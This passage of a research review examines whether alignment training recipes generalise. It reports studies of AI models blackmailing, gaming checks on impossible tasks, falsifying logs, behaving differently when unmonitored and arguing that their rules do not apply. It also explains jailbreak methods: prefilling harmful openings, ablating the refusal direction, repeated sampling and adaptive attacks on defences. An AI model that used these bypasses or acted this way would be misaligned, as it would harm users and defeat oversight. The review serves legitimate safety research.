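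The experiment OpenAI published in March 2026 tested the effect of the same documents on more realistic tasks. Of its three o4-mini-sized models, one was trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, one on the same amount about misaligned AI, and one on neither. After identical reasoning training, all three scored similarly on science and programming tests, so differences in ability can't explain differences in their behavior.

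| Tests | Distance from the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions behind the documents | Same scenarios, multiple choice | Aligned documents best, misaligned documents worst |
| Textbook questions | New scenarios, multiple choice | Same order, smaller gaps |
| Seven chat tests | New topics, free answers | The two document models scored alike on five; neither fell below the third model |
| Agent tests | Tools, longer tasks, reasons to cheat | No significant difference on average |

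The chat tests varied widely. One resampled the last turn of real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw out deception. Another posed difficult trade-offs in twelve fields, including health and law. The model trained on misaligned documents did better on these trade-offs than the one trained on aligned documents, but worse on a blackmail scenario.

The agent tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by gaming the checks. The model trained on aligned documents did best on tests of collusion and falsified logs, and worst on a test of verifying long documents. In both the chat and the agent tests, further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than training on the documents did.

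Topic, format and stakes all changed between the first row of the table and the last, so the experiment can't show which of them weakened the effect. A researcher could test format alone by presenting the same scenario as a multiple-choice question, a conversation and a task with tools, while keeping the topic and stakes the same.

According to the theory behind the recipe, training on misaligned documents, which describe AI misbehaving, should make a model worse. It did on the multiple-choice questions, but in chat it mostly helped as much as training on documents about well-behaved AI. The benefit in chat must therefore come from something both sets of documents share, not from the examples of good behavior.

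Test recognition is one possible explanation. OpenAI suggests another, that the documents make alignment failures more noticeable to the model, which then learns good tendencies more efficiently in reinforcement learning. In either case, if OpenAI had trained only the first and third models, the chat results would have seemed to show that good examples work.

The earlier experiment provided a hint of this. After post-training, the model that had read about misaligned AI throughout its training made misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But when Tice and colleagues added documents about misaligned AI only late in base training, the finished models did worse than the ordinary one, at 42% and 43%. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference, which is a reason to be cautious about simple accounts of what models learn from these documents.

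### Replies to the negative result

OpenAI says another version of the recipe might do better because it tried only one type of document, in one quantity, at one point in training, with no safety training afterwards.

The type of document probably does matter. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AI characters, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% although the material was not aimed at blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks meant to teach harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's reinforcement learning taught mathematics and code. The result shows that training on other documents can affect behavior in less similar situations, but not that the improvement would have lasted through OpenAI's training.

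Inserting documents earlier in training seems less promising. Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training and without a system prompt, models chose misaligned options 13% of the time when aligned documents were spread throughout base training and 15% when they were added only in the last 1%. That comparison covers only questions close to the documents, so it leaves open whether early insertion helps on questions unlike them.

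OpenAI's 340 million tokens was not a small amount by the standards of this research. The late insertion used not much more, about 500 million, and Li and colleagues reduced harmful behaviour in email agents with only 41 million tokens of documents. OpenAI's model may have needed more because of the reasoning training that followed.

The lack of safety training is the most serious objection. Documents may have little effect on their own but a large one in combination with later examples of good conduct, because they affect what the model learns from those examples. Li and colleagues showed this by training two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on different documents. One set attributed a taste for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations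 about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

In the email-agent experiment, training on documents alone or conversations alone had far less effect than training on both. The conversations were single exchanges without tools, while the test was a long task in which the agent had to discover the dilemma and accept its own replacement. The improvement carried over to a task that differed considerably in format and stakes. OpenAI's models had no conversations of this sort to learn from.

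Baines and colleagues tested how much documents help when the later fine-tuning examples don't cover every rule. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter with seven rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The documents covered all seven rules, but the fine-tuning examples involved only five. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model (27 billion).

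The documents helped, but the larger model still broke the undemonstrated rules nearly half the time. Removing worked examples of those rules from the documents, and leaving only descriptions, reduced the benefit. In a second setting, based on a fictional version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

In one experiment from the shipping world, the charter and the cheapest price led to the same choice in every fine-tuning example. A model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time when the two later conflicted. When 164 of the 8,192 examples instead favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, both versions endorsed the charter about equally often, so a chat test would have missed the difference.

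The first model kept following the charter as the charter's crew became more expensive, whereas the second abandoned it more and more often. Testing a behaviour at several prices is an easy way to measure how well it carries over when the stakes change, and a single average would have hidden how the second model's behaviour changed with price.

The method of later training also mattered. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning and by 8 with reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew. This fits OpenAI's finding that the effect faded after reasoning training. The shipping task is simple and artificial, though, and most conditions had only one training run.

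Supervised fine-tuning may improve alignment more consistently than midtraining on documents. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) used an auditor model that pressed the trained model for five turns to violate a trait, adjusting the pressure as it went. Supervised fine-tuning improved results on all their alignment tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Midtraining improved results on most of the tests and often added to the effect of fine-tuning.

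### Constitutional midtraining

A larger experiment used a constitution instead of scenarios. The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* reports that Desiree Cho and colleagues midtrained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about Anthropic's constitution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the documents, which totaled 394 million tokens. The control received only ordinary midtraining text. The researchers tested every model after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics problems.

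| Test | After midtraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar safety questions | Better than control | Better | Better |
| Blackmail rate compared with control | 18.5 points lower | 18.7 points lower | 17.5 points lower |
| Behaving the same when unmonitored | Better | No lasting advantage | No lasting advantage |
| Holding firm under two turns of pressure | Better | No lasting advantage | No lasting advantage |
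| Resolving conflicts between values | Better | No lasting advantage | No lasting advantage |

The constitution documents kept their advantage over the control on questions about what an AI should do and on blackmail, but the advantage faded when someone pushed back or two values conflicted. The constitution therefore carried over well to new topics and less well to situations where good behaviour was harder. Blackmail is an exception, since that scenario also puts the model under pressure. Supervised fine-tuning made all the models blackmail more, including the control, but the constitution documents kept the rate lower.

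Cho and colleagues' study and OpenAI's agree on most of what both measured, although they seem to contradict each other. In both, the benefit on written safety questions survived later training, and models trained on text about AI alignment did substantially better on blackmail tests than a model that was not. OpenAI's negative result came from agents working with tools after reasoning training. Cho and colleagues used neither those agent tests nor reinforcement learning.

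Their study also lacks the control that made OpenAI's result interesting, a model that had read about an AI breaking its constitution. Without that control, it can't show whether the principles helped or whether any long reading about AI ethics would have done the same. Varying the order of the documents and adding passages of explicit reasoning made little lasting difference, so the researchers concluded that the presence of the content matters more than its structure. That conclusion is at least compatible with OpenAI's suggestion about noticing alignment failures. The study also had no run that gave the same content as conversations during supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't establish that midtraining is the best stage for it.

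Since the documents and models are public, another group could settle much of this. It would need to write a matching set of documents about an AI that violates the constitution, put both models through reasoning training, and test them as agents.

### How widely bad data carry over

Fine-tuning can change behaviour in situations unlike its training data, and emergent misalignment is the clearest case. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then claimed that AI should enslave humans. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect in the original experiments was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

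Other kinds of training can have the same effect as insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in several fields, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice. The effect also appeared in models without safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that earlier studies found it across model families and sizes, even with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the lowest rank possible.

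Damage from fine-tuning also carries over from one format to another. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on chat answers containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned in chat and chose the misaligned action much more often on the multiple-choice questions. The documents about aligned AI gave no consistent protection. After fine-tuning on the risky financial advice, the model previously trained on those documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

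In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning GPT-4o on correct advice or secure code produced no broad misalignment. This result doesn't show whether good data carries over as widely as bad data, because GPT-4o already behaved well, which left little room for broad improvement.

Repairing a damaged model is more informative. In the same study, 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, so good data can evidently have broad effects, at least on the standard questions. But those examples may only have restored behaviour that GPT-4o had learned from far more training, and the earlier work on conditional misalignment showed that bad behaviour can return when the questions resemble the harmful data. Del Pinal and colleagues' Mistral models are a fairer test because they began without safety training. Their safety examples covered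 only harassment, yet the models became safer on a general set of harmful requests. However, this tests only a change of topic within chat, and refusal may be one of the easier behaviours to spread.

Part of the apparent asymmetry comes from how researchers count. In the experiment on character training and bad advice, the ordinary Qwen model gave critically misaligned answers 7% of the time. That rate is alarming because a model should never give such answers, but a recipe that improved only 7% of answers on unrelated topics would look like a failure. Misaligned answers are also easier to produce than aligned ones, because any one fault, such as dishonesty, callousness or recklessness, is enough to make an answer misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions.

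Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people and looks instead at how similar the data are in the base model's internal representations. Zhang and colleagues have evidence that fits this approach. They predicted a model's alignment scores on individual questions from its internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning. The fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar directions for training and test prompts.

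If this view is right, a test that looks remote to a person may be close to the training data for the model. For example, the model may represent both insecure code and a wish to rule the world as things a malicious assistant would write. A recipe's success on a seemingly distant test could therefore be weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone with the starting model's weights can check how close a test is by comparing the model's activations on the training examples and on the test questions, although there is no agreed threshold between near and far.

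*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* proposes a more direct safeguard for bad data, which also works for good data. An ordinary safety score after fine-tuning combines behaviour the model already had, change within the training topic, and change beyond it. The publisher of the farm-animal recipe could separate these by reporting the starting model's score on every test, the gain on questions about farm animals, and the gains on the pet, customer and canteen-agent tests.

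## Shallow and deep changes in behaviour

A recipe can improve a model's answers on unfamiliar topics and still leave most of the model as it was. Researchers call such a change shallow, but they use the word for at least three different things:

- Token depth is how far into a response the change reaches. A model with little token depth may have learned only to open with a refusal. If something gets it past the opening, it carries on as the starting model would.
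- Persistence is how well a trait holds when someone tells the model to drop it.
- Internal spread is how many separate parts of the network the behaviour depends on. If it depends on one, a single change to the model's activations can switch it off.

Llama 2 7B Chat, an assistant from Meta, resisted human-written jailbreaks but did badly against other attacks. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that these jailbreaks, many of which tell a model to ignore its rules, succeeded 0.1% of the time. When the researchers removed one direction from the model's activations, the rate was 22.6% with Meta's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), researchers wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer and let the model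 continue, which produced harmful answers 42% of the time. The two papers used different requests and judges, but those differences can't explain gaps this large.

It is also common for a change to have great token depth but be easy to undo. For example, a system prompt that asks for verse changes every line of a response, but a user can often reverse this with one sentence.

### How far into a response the change reaches

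Qi and colleagues measure token depth by giving two models the same request and the same beginning of a response, then comparing the probabilities they assign to the next token. In their experiments, one model is a finished assistant and the other is the base model it came from. At position k, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(k) = Σ p_trained(v) · ln[p_trained(v) / p_start(v)]

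The sum runs over every token v that could come next. For each token, the formula divides the trained model's probability by the other model's, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by the trained model's probability. If the two models give every token the same probability, D(k) is zero.

Suppose someone asks how to break into a house. The probabilities below are invented, and each "anything else" row counts as a single token.

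| Position | Next token | Starting model | Trained model | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the response | "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.02 | |
| | "I" | 0.10 | 0.95 | |
| | Anything else | 0.20 | 0.03 | 2.01 |
| After "First, check whether the" | "door" | 0.60 | 0.55 | |
| | "window" | 0.30 | 0.33 | |
| | Anything else | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.005 |

The trained model is more likely than the starting model to begin its answer with "I cannot". But a few words into a harmful answer, the two models behave nearly the same, and the trained model will probably go on to explain, for example, how to commit a burglary. The comparison has to use a harmful answer that someone else wrote, because the trained model would refuse on its own and never get that far.

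Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used these pairs to compare the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. In both families, the divergence between the chat and base models was much higher over the first few tokens of the answers than later on.

A refusal opening is also enough to make a model without safety training look safe. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the same words cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The safety-trained Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Both base models had already learned how a refusal continues during pretraining, so safety training could get a good score by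 changing only how responses begin.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from individual tokens. The researchers found the 50 tokens whose probability differed most between Qwen 2.5 7B's assistant and base versions, among them "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more probable throughout the base model's responses cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens made little difference. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the share only to 41.5%. The researchers conclude that safety relies on a limited set of tokens, but the blocking result is weak evidence for this because a base model has little safety training to lose.

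To make the change deeper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse from the start. The rest of the time, they gave it between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to break off and refuse. They also trained it to reproduce its original answers to harmless requests, to keep it useful.

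The divergence at later positions rose markedly. With five harmful tokens already written, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

However, the test closely resembled the training, since both began with harmful text. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harmful text comes later. They let Llama 2 7B Chat begin a refusal, cut it off at a random point and inserted the beginning of a harmful answer. The table gives the share of harmful continuations for insertions of 25 and 100 tokens.

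| Extra training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75% and 84% | 77% and 86% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 4% and 21% | 18% and 34% |
| Recovery from harmful text inserted anywhere | 7% and 21% | 3% and 6% |

Recovery training carried over only partly to the new position. Training on insertions did better at that position and about as well on most harmful openings. Lyu and colleagues therefore argue that depth from the start of a response is an incomplete goal, and that a model should be able to recover wherever it goes wrong.

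A recipe that made a model write in capital letters would also produce high divergence late in a response, so late divergence isn't good in itself. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, reports high, sustained divergence on safety data and low divergence on general data, which is a better sign that the change is confined to safety. Even then, the model may be reacting to superficial features of the request. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that safety training favours simple cues, such as the word "exploit" or the formatting markers around a user's message, over the meaning of the request. A model that refuses at length whenever it sees "exploit" has token depth without understanding what it is refusing.

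The starting model also affects the result. If a recipe starts from a finished assistant, low divergence at later positions may mean only that the developer's training had already made the change. A publisher can check this by also comparing the trained model with the original base model.

### Why training changes the opening most

Lyu and colleagues attribute the pattern in supervised fine-tuning and DPO to the base model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun. Supervised fine-tuning raises the score of each target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, this factor is 0.95. After "I cannot fulfill your", the next word may already have a probability of 0.98, so the factor is only 0.02.

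The theorem assumes that after some position, the base model gives every token of the training response a probability above 1 − ε. Training signals from those positions are then at most of order √ε, and the fine-tuned model's predictions there stay close to the base model's. The proof also requires a learning rate low enough to limit the total movement of the weights, and a bound on how sharply the predictions respond to changes in the weights.

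Real text is less predictable than that. The researchers measured Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that the probabilities rose after the first few tokens but settled at around 0.5, which they call a soft version of their assumption. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so the argument explains why the model learns less from later tokens, but not why it would learn almost nothing from them.

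*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a different explanation for reinforcement learning. Let h_t be the expected harmfulness of the whole response, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the training signal at position t is the covariance between h_t and the change in the weights that would make the chosen token more probable. After "I cannot", the rest will almost certainly be a refusal whether the next word is "help" or "assist". The choice doesn't affect h_t, so the covariance is zero and there is no training signal at that position. The harm horizon is Young's term for the last position where the choice of token still affects h_t.

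Qi and colleagues argued informally in 2024 that a model which always opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening during training, so training doesn't penalise what would have followed. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, likewise describe a training signal that weakens over the course of a response.

Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation, is stronger than the proof supports for real models. The training signal at later tokens is exactly zero only if the early tokens completely determine the harm. The result about where training ends up also assumes a weak penalty for harm, a second penalty for drifting from the base model, and separate parameters for each position. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns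 from the early tokens can affect later ones.

Both explanations predict that recovery examples will help, because these examples reward the model for turning back after harmful text. Young calculates the effect of an idealised version, which adds a bonus for tokens such as "Sorry" that begin a recovery. The bonus raises the log-odds of beginning to recover at position t by μγ^(t−1), where μ is its strength and γ controls how fast it fades. If the base model has a 1% chance of beginning to recover, μ is 5 and γ is 0.98, the chance rises to 60% at the first position but only 6% at the fiftieth. The formula covers only the start of a recovery, so the model could still write "Sorry for the delay" and continue with the harmful text.

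*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead moved the decision to comply or refuse later. Its models first write an assessment of what the user wants, then the word COMPLY or REFUSE, and then a reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing the correct word in the last turn of a conversation that the researchers know to be harmful or benign.

The trained model diverged from the same model given only the instructions for this format. The divergence spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. The table shows the models' results on five sets of harmful multi-turn conversations and on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

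| | Llama 3.1 8B, safe replies | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless requests refused | Qwen3 8B, safe replies | Qwen3 8B, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| Format instructions only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| After training | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |

Both safety and needless refusals increase substantially. Ma and colleagues say their design removes the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates. But when they overwrote the decision, the reply could become either safer or less safe, so the decision is still an obvious target for an attacker who can write part of the response. Training did make the reply safer even after a wrong decision. The divergence curve alone would not have shown any of this, which is a reason to report it together with tests that interfere with the response.

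### Whether a trait holds when the model is told to drop it

A caring or sarcastic manner runs through a whole response, whereas a refusal is easy to recognise by its opening. For traits like these, persistence is often the more useful measure. The main public evidence comes from Open Character Training, in which Maiya and colleagues trained eleven personas into each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

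The first stage of training used DPO to make each model prefer in-character answers to its ordinary ones. In the second stage, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and this material was then used for supervised fine-tuning. Maiya and colleagues call this second stage introspection, and it is meant to fill in details of the persona that the ten-sentence constitution leaves out.

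What a model says about its own personality is a poor guide to how it behaves, so the researchers measured what they call revealed preferences:

1. They gave the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which.
2. The model answered an ordinary user's request.
3. A judge model decided which trait the answer expressed.
4. After 25,000 such contests, the researchers gave each trait an Elo score.

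The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the loving persona. Training on the constitution gave the three models much the same character, including traits the constitution didn't mention. However, the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the preferred answers for the DPO stage.

To test persistence, the researchers took 500 new prompts and added eight instructions meant to break the persona. One instruction was to "respond in a natural, genuine way that feels true to your real identity". A small classifier then predicted which of the eleven personas had written each response. The researchers compared four ways of producing a persona: a system prompt, activation steering, DPO alone, and DPO followed by introspection.

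With system prompts, models often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Full character training had the highest average score. Steering also tended to make models exaggerate, and a judge found the trained models' responses more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model.

In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". F1 scores measured how well the classifier recognised the intended persona.

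| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

These results are good evidence that training changes a model's default character, but weaker evidence that the character resists pressure. If a model is now sarcastic by default, it can obey a request to be its real self by staying sarcastic. Telling it to stop being sarcastic would be a harder test, although with most personas the model should obey, since a user who asks for a plain answer about a medical problem should get one.

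The classifier is also limited because it learned from responses by the same models and had only the eleven personas to choose from. It can recognise rhyme or flattery, but a recognisable manner doesn't prove that the model holds a value. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity and recommend human raters. Nathan Lambert, one of Maiya's co-authors, says in *Opening the black box of character training* (2025) that the method needs more work and that it is easy to imprint a character but hard to make the data match one's intentions.

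Some traits can be tested in ways that depend less on style. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models to avoid gambles, a trait that shows up in their choices. Where the training worked, the preference survived changes in how the researchers presented the decision. Models trained directly on examples from the benchmark often failed when the list of options was removed, answering in their training format and staking the whole budget. But character training didn't consistently beat these simpler methods on the other transfer tests. It also worked much better in Gemma than in the other model families, although all of them could play the character when prompted.

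None of this establishes that a persistent character makes a model safe, because the classifier looked for personas in answers to ordinary prompts, not for harm. A model may also keep using the language of its values while violating them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* gave gpt-oss-20b a constitution that forbids helping with serious harm, then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the models with character training gave harmful answers 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. By the end, their rate was nearly as high as the original model's.

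The character training still affected how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. Reminding the trained models of the constitution didn't bring their refusals back. A test that looked only for references to the constitution's values might have counted the trained models' arguments as a sign of deep character.

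### How widely the change spreads inside the network

At each token, a model's activations form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to recognisable concepts. Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that corresponds to refusal by comparing a model's average activations on harmful requests with its average activations on harmless ones.

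They found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it made the models answer most of the harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This is causal evidence because changing the activations changed the models' behaviour.

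Even in the original results, the direction did not fully explain the models' behaviour. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B Chat gave harmful answers to 63% of requests without its default system prompt but to only 4% with it. The Qwen models showed no such gap. The larger Llama model could evidently still produce safe answers without the direction when the system prompt instructed it to.

Later work has complicated the picture in several ways:

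- *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found whole regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five independent dimensions in every model tested.
- *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. Under some jailbreaks, a model stops refusing but still represents the request as harmful.
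- Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are dangerous, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, which means angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees.

Joad and colleagues also explain why a single direction had seemed sufficient. Adding any of the 11 directions made models refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected how they refused. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals of dangerous requests, but the models still refused between 30% and 50% of vague or impossible ones. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal reduced refusals in general. Models can therefore represent reasons for refusing in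 many ways, but these seem to share a common control.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites two studies that looked for the parts of a network involved in safety. One traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The other attributed over 90% of the causal effect to about 5% of neurons. The paper's own comparison of three training methods on three models found that how a model computes refusals depends on the training method as well as the data. The publisher of a recipe therefore can't assume that its model has the same weak point as Llama 2, or that it has no weak point.

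*EvalSafetyGap* warns against concluding that safety training merely attaches a filter to an unchanged model, because finding the parts responsible for some refusals reveals little about safety as a whole. Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that a model can still classify requests as harmful even after it stops refusing them.

The evidence is also almost entirely about refusal. Honesty and concern for animals may not depend on a single direction, even though refusal nearly does. A group with a recipe for training these traits could look for directions that distinguish the trained behaviour, remove them one at a time, and count how many it takes before the model behaves like the starting model again. It could remove random directions as a control.

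### When a shallow change is enough

All of these tests interfere with the model in ways that most users never will, such as writing the first words of its answer or editing its activations. Without interference, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to none of the 330 requests in Qi and colleagues' comparison of openings. A company that hosts a model can also block users from writing the start of a response. For such a service, a change confined to the opening may be enough, and deeper training may have drawbacks such as the extra refusals in *ShallowDefend*.

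The argument is sound but incomplete, because a model can fail to open with a refusal even when nobody else writes its first tokens. Models usually choose their words partly at random. Qi and colleagues sampled repeatedly from Llama 2 7B Chat with varied settings and got harmful answers for 55% of requests. Recovery training cut this to 11%. An ordinary user won't sample this way, but a popular service generates many responses. If a model fails to open with a refusal once in a thousand harmful requests, and half of those responses turn out harmful, a million harmful requests will produce about 500 harmful answers.

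Agents are a harder case. An agent asked to tidy a company's files has no reason to refuse at the start, and the first sign of trouble may be in a document it opens at the thirtieth step. By then it has written thousands of tokens of cooperative text, so a habit of opening with "I cannot" won't help unless the model can also stop mid-task.

The argument also works only for recipes that teach refusal. A model asked to plan a canteen's meals can begin with "Here is a menu for the week" whether or not the canteen's suppliers treat their animals well. A recipe that teaches compassion has to affect which dishes come next, so changing only the opening would fail even in ordinary use.

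A group that publishes a model's weights cannot control who runs them. Anyone who downloads the model can write the start of its responses or alter its activations, and no hosting rule will prevent this. A publisher that has tested only plain requests can still claim that the model refuses them in a chat window, which is useful to many small companies, but the claim should name that setting.

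## Resistance to jailbreaks

To claim that a recipe makes a model resistant to jailbreaks, a publisher has to show how the model behaves when someone tries to make it misbehave. A jailbreak test takes a set of harmful requests, changes each one to try to get past the model's training, and counts how often the model helps. One success proves that someone can break the model that way, but even many failed attempts don't prove that other attempts would fail.

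The usual result is an attack success rate. For N harmful requests,

ASR = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ

where Sᵢ is 1 if the attack on request i succeeded and 0 if it failed. The formula leaves open how many attempts the attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported 89% for a new attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for an older one. The new attack drew 392 answers to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, whereas the older attack got a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²), so the two rates measure different things.

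The researchers also gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, a judge flagged at least one answer. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on the same model, though with a different judge. Some of the requests weren't harmful; one was for tips on using adult dating apps. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts per request and the success rate without a jailbreak over the same number of attempts.

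### The average attack and the worst one

Most papers report the success rate of each attack on a fixed list, or the average. A determined attacker needs only one method that works, so the worst-case rate matters more than the average against such an attacker. The worst-case rate is the share of requests for which at least one attack available to the attacker works, and it can't be lower than the rate for the strongest attack on the list.

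Training can greatly improve a model's average resistance to jailbreaks but barely improve its worst case. In *SoK*, a systematic comparison of jailbreaks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on HarmBench, then attacked it in 13 ways using requests unlike those in HarmBench. The table shows six of the 13 attacks.

| Kind of attack | Success before training | Success after training |
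|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the model's token probabilities | 94% | 92% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 88% | 84% |
| Conversation over several turns | 82% | 70% |
| Variations on ready-made templates | 62% | 10% |
| Small random changes to the text | 48% | 2% |
| Requests in cipher | 46% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 55% | 37% |

Training cut successful attacks by a third on average, but one attack still worked on 92% of the requests. The worst-case success rate was therefore at least 92% after training, compared with at least 94% before it. A paper that gave only the average would omit this.

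Even the strongest attack on a fixed list may understate the worst case, because it wasn't designed for the model being tested. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, sees how the model responds and revises the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used automated search, attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

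Three of the 12 defences train the model, which makes them the closest to a public recipe. MetaSecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in the material it processes. Attacks against it succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed test and 96% of the time when they were adaptive. Circuit Breakers, a fine-tuning defence against jailbreaks, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests. Yet in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, it had cut the success rate of the probability-guided search on Llama 3 8B from 97% to roughly 10%. The set-ups differ, but a reader of that comparison alone would have had no warning of the total failure on HarmBench.

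Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and picked the attack most likely to beat each defence. They tested whether an attacker could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. Effort matters to the publisher of a recipe because a model that takes an expert a day to jailbreak is safer in practice than one that anyone can jailbreak with a prompt copied from a forum. Tests with known attacks help estimate how well a model resists people who copy prompts.

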